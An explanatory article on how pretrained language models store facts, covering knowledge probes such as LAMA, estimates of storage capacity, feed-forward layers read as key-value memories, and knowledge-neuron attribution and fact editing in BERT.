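# Adding factual knowledge to pretrained language models with adapters, key-value memories and extended feed-forward layers

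## Facts in a pretrained model and the ways to add more

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can then answer many factual questions without consulting a document, because it stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. However, its coverage of rare facts and some specialist fields is poor, and it lacks facts newer than its training data. Retraining a large model to fill these gaps is expensive and can damage what the model already does well, so researchers have designed components that attach to a pretrained model and store extra facts. The pretrained model is then called the base model, and its weights are "frozen" if they stay fixed while the new components train.

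### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. This vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the token's first hidden state, and every later layer revises it.

When a model processes the unfinished sentence "Baku is the capital of", each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors of length *d* from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query *q* with the keys of the tokens before it, gives token *j* a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), and adds up the values using those weights. The hidden state at "of" can therefore pick up information from "Baku" and "capital".

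The feed-forward layer then processes each token's hidden state separately. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) write this layer as FF(*x*) = *f*(*xK*ᵀ)*V*, where *x* is the hidden state, *K* and *V* are learned matrices, and *f* is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying by *K* gives one intermediate number per "neuron", and *V* turns those numbers back into a vector of the original length. Many researchers read the rows of *K* and *V* as the keys and values of a memory. The model adds the output of both parts to the hidden state, so earlier information remains unless a later layer cancels it.

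After the last layer, the model computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state at the final token. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* turn *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the fact, it assigns most of the probability to "Azerbaijan".

Pretraining doesn't require anyone to label facts. The training program shows the model real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. A network can predict a sentence about Baku more easily if its weights hold the fact in that sentence, so training stores some facts in the weights. BERT and T5, two older Google models that come up often in this field, learned from variants of this task. BERT fills in single hidden tokens using the words on both sides, and T5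 fills in longer missing spans.

### Testing what the weights hold

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A database of these triples is called a knowledge graph. Most of the facts in this literature come from Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) turned subject-relation-object triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences and gave them to pretrained models without further training. The largest part of its test, LAMA, covers 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Each relation has one handwritten template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. Precision at one is the share of facts for which the correct object ranks first, and precision at ten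 is the share for which it ranks in the top ten.

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached a precision at one of 32.3% on these facts. A pipeline that extracted triples from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. BERT-large's result was surprising in 2019, but it looks weaker beside the 22.0% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Its lead over that baseline depended on the type of relation. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline scored under 2%. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored 24.3%, about two points above the baseline.

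LAMA can underestimate or overestimate what a model knows. A single template can miss a fact that another wording would bring out, so the score is a lower bound. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that raised BERT's scores considerably just by varying the prompts. Other items were too easy, and *CoLAKE* (2020) reports results on LAMA-UHN, a subset that excludes them. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned little more than which names tend to occur together. Consistent with this, they found that accuracy rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did.

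A model's factual knowledge comes from the names in its pretraining text, whatever form that knowledge takes. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models pretrained on anonymised text. With 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 34.7% on LAMA and the anonymised one 3.9%. With 3 billion, the scores were 40.3% and 3.8%. A model can therefore answer very few LAMA questions from grammar and general plausibility alone.

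*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) used ordinary questions, which are more natural than fill-in-the-blank sentences. Question-answering systems of the time had an encyclopedia to search. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 (trained it further on example questions and answers) and then gave it only the question, with no text to search, a task called closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz leagues, the score rose from 29.1% for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion. On Natural Questions, which come from web searches, it rose from 25.9% to 32.6%.

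The scoring rule was exact match, which puts the answer in lower case, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and accepts it only if the result is identical to a reference answer. This can reject correct answers from a model that writes freely. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers that the rule had rejected, only 62% were truly wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently, another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. Adjusting for these cases raised the accuracy from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Exact-match scores in the older papers are suspect for the same reasons, especially where two systems phrase their answers differently.

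### Which facts are missing

Models have grown enormously since T5 but still lack many rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested about 200 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models scored almost no better than older ones of the same size, although small models improved greatly at reasoning over the same period. On the rarest tier, which includes questions about computer scientists with a few dozen citations, the best models scored 22–28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

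A model's size limits how many facts it can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled datasets to measure a ceiling of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Jia and colleagues nonetheless report that memorising all of Wikidata is nearly impossible in ordinary pretraining. The study they base this on estimated that it would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the facts. The repetition now looks like the harder condition to meet, because the largest open model in Li's set already has 1.6 trillion parameters, while ordinary text may state an obscure fact only once or twice.

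However, a wrong answer does not prove that a fact is absent. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text preceding the fact and let it continue, or asked about the fact with that text in view. To test recall, they asked plain questions in both directions, from subject to object and back. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning and 11–12% with it. Obscurity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower on storage and 21 points lower on recall for the least visited pages than for the most visited.

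Li's scores alone don't show whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to recall, but his results with reasoning give some indication. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. In Li's data, reasoning improved scores on the middle tiers but not on the rarest. The most likely explanation is that frontier models have stored most of Wikipedia but lack much of what is outside it. If a fact is already in the weights, an added module can only help by making it easier to recall.

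Models show a similar shortfall in specialist fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%. When GPT-5 failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time, despite an instruction to abstain when unsure. Models have improved quickly since then, but a gap remains. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, even though this version drops questions that had become too easy.

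No amount of public pretraining text can supply facts that are private or new. One of the questions that T5 "failed" asked for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The reference answer was Karen Bradley, but the model gave her predecessor, James Brokenshire.

### Retraining, prompting or attaching

A direct way to add facts is to continue training the model's weights. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates hidden, which raised the 11-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA from 50.1% to 60.5%. They also pointed out that the training objective doesn't guarantee that the model will learn any particular fact and provides no way to update or delete one.

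Training a model on new material can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or facts. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Training changes them to make the new documents more probable, and nothing protects an old fact unless the old text is included too. A long sequence of small edits to the weights carries the same risk. In their October 2026 survey, *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues describe how such edits overwrite earlier associations and eventually disturb general ability, with the damage growing as the edits accumulate.

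Another way to supply facts is to put them in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. This is usually done with retrieval, in which one component finds relevant text in an outside collection and the model reads it along with the question. Retrieval works very well for short factual questions. Models with tools score almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test meant to measure recall from the weights. The owner of a text collection can also quote a source exactly and correct or delete an entry. However, the model must process the retrieved text at every request, which takes more computation as the text gets longer, and the prompt has a maximum size.

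The remaining choice is to attach new parameters. In their survey, Huang and colleagues divide this into two steps. An acquisition step turns a source of knowledge into parameters φ, and a composition step combines φ with the base model's weights θ whenever the model runs. In LoRA, a common kind of adapter (a small trainable module beside a frozen model), φ is a pair of thin matrices *B* and *A*, and composition replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*. They count φ as attached memory only if it consists of continuous parameters, comes from a separate acquisition step, and remains a distinct object when the model is in use. Ordinary fine-tuning fails the last condition because it stores the new knowledge in θ itself.

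Keeping φ separate means that removing it restores the original model. Forgetting can still occur, because φ can change answers unrelated to the new facts while it is in place, and repeated writing to the same φ can overwrite what it held before.

### Where the new parameters sit, and when they form

Huang and colleagues sort these methods by where the model reads φ and by whether φ is formed before or during deployment. The second criterion depends only on when φ itself is formed. Some systems, for example, use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. If the hypernetwork produces an adapter from a document that a user has just supplied, the survey counts that adapter as formed during deployment, even if the hypernetwork finished training months earlier.

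| Where the model reads φ | Formed before deployment | Formed during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Trained vectors that precede the prompt; tables indexed by the input tokens | A passage compressed into a few vectors |
| Attention | Keys and values that an encoder computes from a knowledge base | A compact state that changes as the model reads |
| Feed-forward layer | Adapters trained on documents; large tables of trainable entries | An adapter that a hypernetwork generates from one document |
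| Several of these | LoRA on attention and feed-forward matrices together | LoRA trained or generated for the text at hand |

Parameters made before deployment tend to take many resources to produce and few to read, and they tend to be permanent. Those that form during deployment adapt at once, but most last only for a request or a session. Additions at the input are the easiest to combine with a frozen model, though their influence has to pass through every layer above. Additions to attention can select among many entries by comparing queries with keys, but they compete with the prompt for attention. Combinations are the most flexible, but when one goes wrong, it is difficult to tell which part is responsible. These are qualitative judgements, because the papers rarely share a benchmark or report resource use in comparable terms.

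The survey is less convincing on the feed-forward layer. It objects that each token accesses this memory independently, "with no content-based selection among entries", yet under the same heading it includes several designs that select a few entries from a large table by matching them against the token's hidden state. Its argument for adding new facts to these layers is that the model already stores its old ones there, and it relies on experiments that trace particular facts to particular feed-forward layers and neurons.

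## The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The idea that facts sit in the feed-forward layers starts from a way of reading their formula. The layer computes *f*(*hK*ᵀ)*V*, where *h* is one token's hidden state. If *k*ᵢ is row *i* of *K* and *v*ᵢ is row *i* of *V*, the same calculation has three steps:

1. Score each row of *K* against the hidden state: *s*ᵢ = *h*·*k*ᵢ.
2. Turn the score into a weight: *w*ᵢ = *f*(*s*ᵢ).
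3. Add up the rows of *V* using those weights: output = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Each *k*ᵢ acts as a key and each *v*ᵢ as the value stored with it, and the pair is a memory slot. Suppose *h* = (1, 2), the layer has three slots, and *f* is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

| Slot | Key | Score | Weight with ReLU | Weight with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
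| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |

The output is 3*v*₁ + 2*v*₃. With *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₃ = (0, −1), this equals (3, −2), and adding it to the hidden state (1, 2) gives (4, 0). The second value, *v*₂, has no effect because its coefficient is zero.

The last column shows the weights that attention would compute from the same scores without its division by √*d*. Attention normalises its weights to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. A feed-forward layer doesn't normalise its weights, so a fourth slot would leave the weights 3, 0 and 2 unchanged, which matters when adding slots to a trained model. Attention also computes its keys and values from the current text, while a feed-forward layer applies the same learned keys and values to every text.

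*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the observation that feed-forward layers resemble attention to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In 2019, another group merged the two by replacing the feed-forward layer with a fixed set of trainable keys and values in attention, and the merged model worked.

Most current models use a gated version of the layer. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, give the form found in Meta's LLaMA models:

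FF(*h*) = *W*_down(Swish(*W*_gate *h*) ⊙ *W*_up *h*)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the *i*th rows of *W*_gate and *W*_up, and *v*ᵢ is the *i*th column of *W*_down, the output is again a weighted sum of values, Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, but with *w*ᵢ = Swish(*h*·*g*ᵢ)(*h*·*u*ᵢ). Each slot now has two keys, *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. For *h* = (1, 2), *g* = (1, 1) and *u* = (0, 1), the weight is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. Changing *u* to (0, −1) makes the weight −5.7, so the layer subtracts the value instead of adding it.

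This algebra holds for any layer of this shape, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that each slot holds one fact. A slot might hold one fact, parts of many facts, a rule of grammar or nothing recognisable, and a single fact might depend on hundreds of slots.

### What trained keys respond to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer at random, 160 in total, and computed each key's weight for every beginning of every sentence in the training text. The beginnings of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

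Graduate students then read the 25 sentence beginnings that gave each key its highest weights and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fit at least one of these patterns.

In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", whether the substitutes were footballers or replacement equipment. From layer 10 upwards most patterns concerned meaning. A key in layer 13 responded to text that stopped partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. As a check, Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from the top examples of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token reduced the weight more than deleting the first, but deleting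 the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys responding to more than the final word.

These patterns are much broader than facts. "Text about television shows" is a topic, and none of the published examples resembles a key for one subject and one relation. The results are also biased towards clear patterns, because annotators saw only the 25 strongest matches for each key from a very large corpus. On ordinary text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's slots had a non-zero weight at any one token, so most of the layer's activity came from matches that no annotator saw.

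### Reading values as words

A value vector has the same length as a hidden state, so one can multiply it by the output matrix that scores the vocabulary after the last layer and see which tokens score highest. This is called projecting the value onto the vocabulary. It assumes that every layer represents information as the last layer does, an assumption that Geva and colleagues described as naive.

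"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared the token each value scored highest with the token that actually followed its key's best-matching example. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 agreement rose, but only to 3.5%, which is still thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. The clearest cases were set phrases. For example, one value in layer 16 scored "line" highest, and its key was activated by phrases such as "one ship of the".

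The layer's prediction usually comes from a combination of slots rather than any single one. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new sentence beginnings through the model and projected each value and each layer's whole output onto the vocabulary. In every layer, the output's top-ranked token differed from that of all 4,096 values in at least 68% of cases. When a value's top token did match, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of", or the input was under five tokens long. A single slot may therefore be enough for a very frequent continuation.

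Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed how one slot changes the output probabilities. Let *e*ₜ be the row of the output matrix for token *t*. The unnormalised probability of *t* is exp(*e*ₜ·*h*), where *h* is the hidden state. Adding *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to *h* multiplies this probability by exp(*w*ᵢ(*e*ₜ·*v*ᵢ)). The dot product *e*ₜ·*v*ᵢ is fixed once training ends, so each value gives a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the weight *w*ᵢ determines how strongly that ranking affects the prediction for the current input. If the dot product is 0.5 and the weight is 3, the slot multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5.

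Annotators then read the 30 highest-ranked tokens for samples of values from the WikiText-103 model and from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One value in GPT-2 ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi" near the top. Unlike the work on keys, this test had a control, which used random vectors with the same mean and spread as the values. In the WikiText-103 model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The concepts were therefore real, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted none. When the annotators excluded punctuation and very common words, projecting a layer's whole output gave worse results than projecting single values.

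The same study gives some causal evidence that values can steer the output in the direction their projection suggests. The researchers hand-picked ten GPT-2 values that favoured harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their weights at 3 for every input. On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though GPT-2 also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment changed the general tone of the text but did not test whether a value holds a particular fact.

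### Single slots against learned features

Researchers often suspect that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. To get around this, many train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features are easier to understand than the model's own slots.

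In one test, a language model describes what activates a slot or feature, then uses the description to predict where it will be active in new text. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, ordinary slots scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Keeping only the ten most active slots for each token raised the slots' score to 0.77, which suggests that many weak activations were obscuring the pattern. But feed-forward layers with random weights scored 0.68, almost as high as the trained layer, so the test provides little evidence about what a layer has stored.

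Both methods looked worse in the human check. One of the researchers read the ten texts that most activated each of 50 slots and 50 autoencoder features, without being told which was which. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the slots and 35 of the features.

This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which every key had a pattern, but the two studies used different standards. In 2020, a key counted as having a pattern if three of its 25 examples had something in common, whereas Ye and colleagues required a clear pattern in what activated the slot. The models also differed in size, training text and type of feed-forward layer. The comparison gives no reason to prefer autoencoder features to slots when looking for facts, and little reason to expect most slots to have a readable label.

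Ye and colleagues also compared the slots with the units of a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the feed-forward layer's output with few active units. Of the layer's 9,216 values, only 527 had a near-identical counterpart among the transcoder's values, and 3,780 had no counterpart that was even loosely similar. Two quite different sets of units can therefore produce roughly the same output, so the layer's slots are only one way to divide up what it does.

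### Moving the layers

If feed-forward layers store facts, their depth in the model may matter. Ikeda and colleagues trained models from scratch, removing the feed-forward layers at some depths and widening them at others to keep the number of parameters the same. They placed the widened layers near the input, in the middle or near the output, and varied the share of the model's layers that had a widened feed-forward layer from 10% to 90%.

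Putting all the feed-forward parameters into 10–30% of the layers usually made the models worse. The most reliable arrangement kept them in the middle 70% of layers and left the first and last layers with attention alone. A 1.2-billion-parameter model arranged this way beat the standard one by a relative 1.3% on average across eight measures. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the relative gain was 3.06%, or about 0.6 percentage points over the standard model's 19.6%.

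With four times as much training text, the average gain at this size fell to 0.04%. Ikeda and colleagues regard their findings as consistent under longer training, which is fair for their 285-million-parameter model, where a gain of about 3% remained. For the larger model, it is safer to conclude that removing the outer feed-forward layers did no harm as long as the middle ones were enlarged. If the outer layers would otherwise have stored facts, other layers could store them instead. A model trained with the usual arrangement may still store facts in its outer layers, so the experiment does not show where existing models store them.

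### How many bits fit

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from models trained on invented biographies. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so an employer drawn at random from a list of 263 carries log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. In the main dataset of *Physics of Language Models*, each person has a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together carry 47.6 bits. Because the facts are random, a model can't guess them from general knowledge. The researchers measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct names and attributes, and used this to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. They ignored the wording of the sentences around the facts.

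Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text raised this to half.

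In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits. A model that has memorised a string can compress it, and the space saved is the amount memorised. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

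Li combines the two results into a range of 2–4 bits per parameter, but those results measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of a string reproduced in its original order. The count in the biography experiments included only names and attributes, and the models could answer questions about them after fine-tuning. Two bits per parameter is the better guide to how many facts a model can hold, provided that training repeats each fact often enough.

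Neither figure is specific to feed-forward layers. When the biography researchers removed every feed-forward layer from GPT-2, it still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 encounters with each fact, so attention can evidently store facts too. After 100 encounters, removing these layers cut the capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, so feed-forward layers seem to help a model learn facts from fewer repetitions. Also at 100 encounters, capacity was lower with gated layers than with plain ones by a factor of about 1.3, which the researchers attributed to less stable training.

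### More facts than slots

These capacities are too high for a layer that stores one fact per slot. A layer of the size that Geva and colleagues studied, with 4,096 slots and hidden states of length 1,024, has about 8.4 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold about a million 16-bit facts, or some 250 per slot, whereas storing one fact per slot would limit it to 4,096 facts.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that such dense storage is possible. Their simplest case is a single matrix. Represent each question *x* by a random vector *e*ₓ of length 1, and its answer by another, *a*ₓ. Then build the matrix *M* = Σ *a*ₓ*e*ₓᵀ, summing over all the facts. Asking question *y* gives

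*Me*ᵧ = *a*ᵧ + Σ *a*ₓ(*e*ₓ·*e*ᵧ), with the sum over all *x* other than *y*.

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from the other facts. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each *e*ₓ·*e*ᵧ is small. The output also only needs to have a larger dot product with *a*ᵧ than with any other answer. A matrix with *d*² entries can therefore store close to *d*² facts, up to factors that grow with the logarithm of the number of facts, provided that no two facts share an answer. Requiring the vectors to be exactly perpendicular would limit it to *d* facts.

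The proof shows that a feed-forward layer with *m* slots can store nearly *md* facts. In outline, the keys are random, and each value is a sum of the answers to all the facts, weighted by how well each question matches the slot's key. Each slot therefore holds a faint trace of every fact, and the layer recovers the right answer only by adding up many slots. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention or its feed-forward part is large enough, which is consistent with the experiment that removed the feed-forward layers.

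A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. The construction also used more parameters than necessary, and its guarantee fell short of the theoretical optimum by a large logarithmic factor. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built layers that stored the same facts with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters. These layers map each question to a compressed version of the answer, then expand it. Their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of normally trained layers. However, packing more facts into a layer made it harder for the rest of a transformer to use.

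Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a reason for this trade-off. In a transformer, attention supplies the question to the layer with some noise from other tokens in the text. The right answer's score must therefore exceed the best wrong answer's by a margin large enough to absorb that noise. For random questions and answers, they proved that the margin of their construction is at least 1 − *C*√(*F* log *F*/(*md*)), where *F* is the number of facts and *C* is a constant. The guaranteed margin shrinks as more facts are stored in a layer of the same size. In their tests, a layer that answered every question correctly on its own could still fail inside a transformer until its margin grew.

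Their construction uses a gated layer, and every value in it is again a sum over all the facts. They point out that models with one fact per neuron fall short of the capacity that trained networks reach. A densely packed layer therefore has no separate entry to find and overwrite for each fact, although some facts may still depend heavily on a few slots, the possibility behind the research on "knowledge neurons". Garcia and colleagues changed facts by replacing the entire layer with a newly built one. When they altered 10% of the facts this way, nearly all the changes succeeded and the other facts stayed intact, while the score of the best earlier editing methods fell as low as 30%. They tested this on a small transformer with an artificial set of facts. In a full-sized model, the new layer would also have to reproduce everything else the old one had learned from text.

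## Evidence for and against knowledge neurons

A feed-forward layer can spread its facts across many neurons and still depend heavily on a few of them for a particular answer. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for those few in BERT by measuring how much each neuron contributed to a correct answer. They called the neurons that mattered to a fact across different wordings of it "knowledge neurons".

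### From activations to a list of neurons

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let *w̄* be the activation that one neuron has at the blank when BERT reads this prompt. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers fix that neuron's activation at *w* and let the rest of the model run as usual. The neuron's attribution score is

Attr = *w̄* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αw̄*) d*α*

Here *P*′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the gradient along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps:

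Attr ≈ (*w̄*/20) Σ *P*′(*kw̄*/20), with *k* running from 1 to 20.

Summing a function's slope over an interval gives its total change, so the exact score equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.50 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.20. The gradient at *w̄* alone could miss this contribution, because the curve may have flattened there.

The full procedure for one fact has four steps:

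1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. Compute the score of every neuron for each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 for more than *p*% of the prompts.

Step 4 should remove neurons that respond to one sentence's grammar or vocabulary. For each relation, the researchers started with *p* at 70 and adjusted it by 5 at a time until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The lists are short partly because of this procedure, so their length is weak evidence that facts occupy only a few neurons.

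### What happened in BERT

Dai and colleagues tested BERT-base on 27,738 facts from ParaRel, a dataset with expert-written templates for each relation. They kept 34 relations, with an average of about nine templates each. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Ranking neurons by raw activation instead of gradient-based attribution gave lists of similar length but with much more overlap: 2.85 neurons for the same relation and 1.92 for different ones.

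Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% in relative terms (from 0.50 to about 0.35, for example). Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Neurons chosen by raw activation had almost no effect in either test. The zeroing result is partly expected, because the attribution score used to select the neurons already measures how much probability is lost when a neuron goes to zero. The doubling test is stronger evidence because it takes the activations outside the range used for selection.

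The researchers also collected web texts that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and hid the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned the subject but had a random word hidden. The type of hidden word changes along with the fact, so a neuron that responds whenever a city name is hidden could produce the same gap. In one example, the neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 on one about enjoying the city. This example still doesn't show whether the neurons respond to Dublin specifically or to capitals in general.

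To update a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vector of each of the fact's knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer was no longer the top prediction in 48.5%. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded. Dai and colleagues judged the damage to other facts to be small.

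This success doesn't show that the old fact was stored in those slots. Adding a word's vector to any strongly active slot should push the output towards that word, and most random neurons are barely active on a given prompt. Neurons that were equally active but had low attribution scores would have been a better comparison.

To erase a relation's facts, the researchers set to zero the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across those facts. They measured perplexity, defined here as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct answers.

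| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The edit mainly damaged predictions for the chosen relation, but BERT already predicted birthplaces and occupations poorly. A perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 1,450 for the right answer. The results for citizenship and work location are more informative, and they show that the edit made the right answers less likely but did not eliminate them.

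### The same method on grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to grammatical agreement, which is not factual knowledge. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", they searched BERT for the neurons responsible for the correct word. The same neuron appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Another appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those".

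Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural. The neuron's effect therefore reflects both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together.

By the procedure's own measures, grammar was about as localised as facts. The neurons for both were in the top layers. To get a list of two to five neurons, the researchers had to set *p* between 62 and 78 for six tests of grammatical agreement, and between about 52 and 81 for six factual relations. These results undermine the idea that attribution picks out a special store for facts, though they are compatible with facts and grammar sharing the same layers.

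Niu and colleagues' more damaging result is that suppressing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cited an earlier evaluation of Dai and colleagues' editing method on two other models and two datasets, in which between 1.66% and 47.86% of edits produced the intended answer. The neurons influence the prediction, but the rest of the model usually contributes enough to keep it unchanged.

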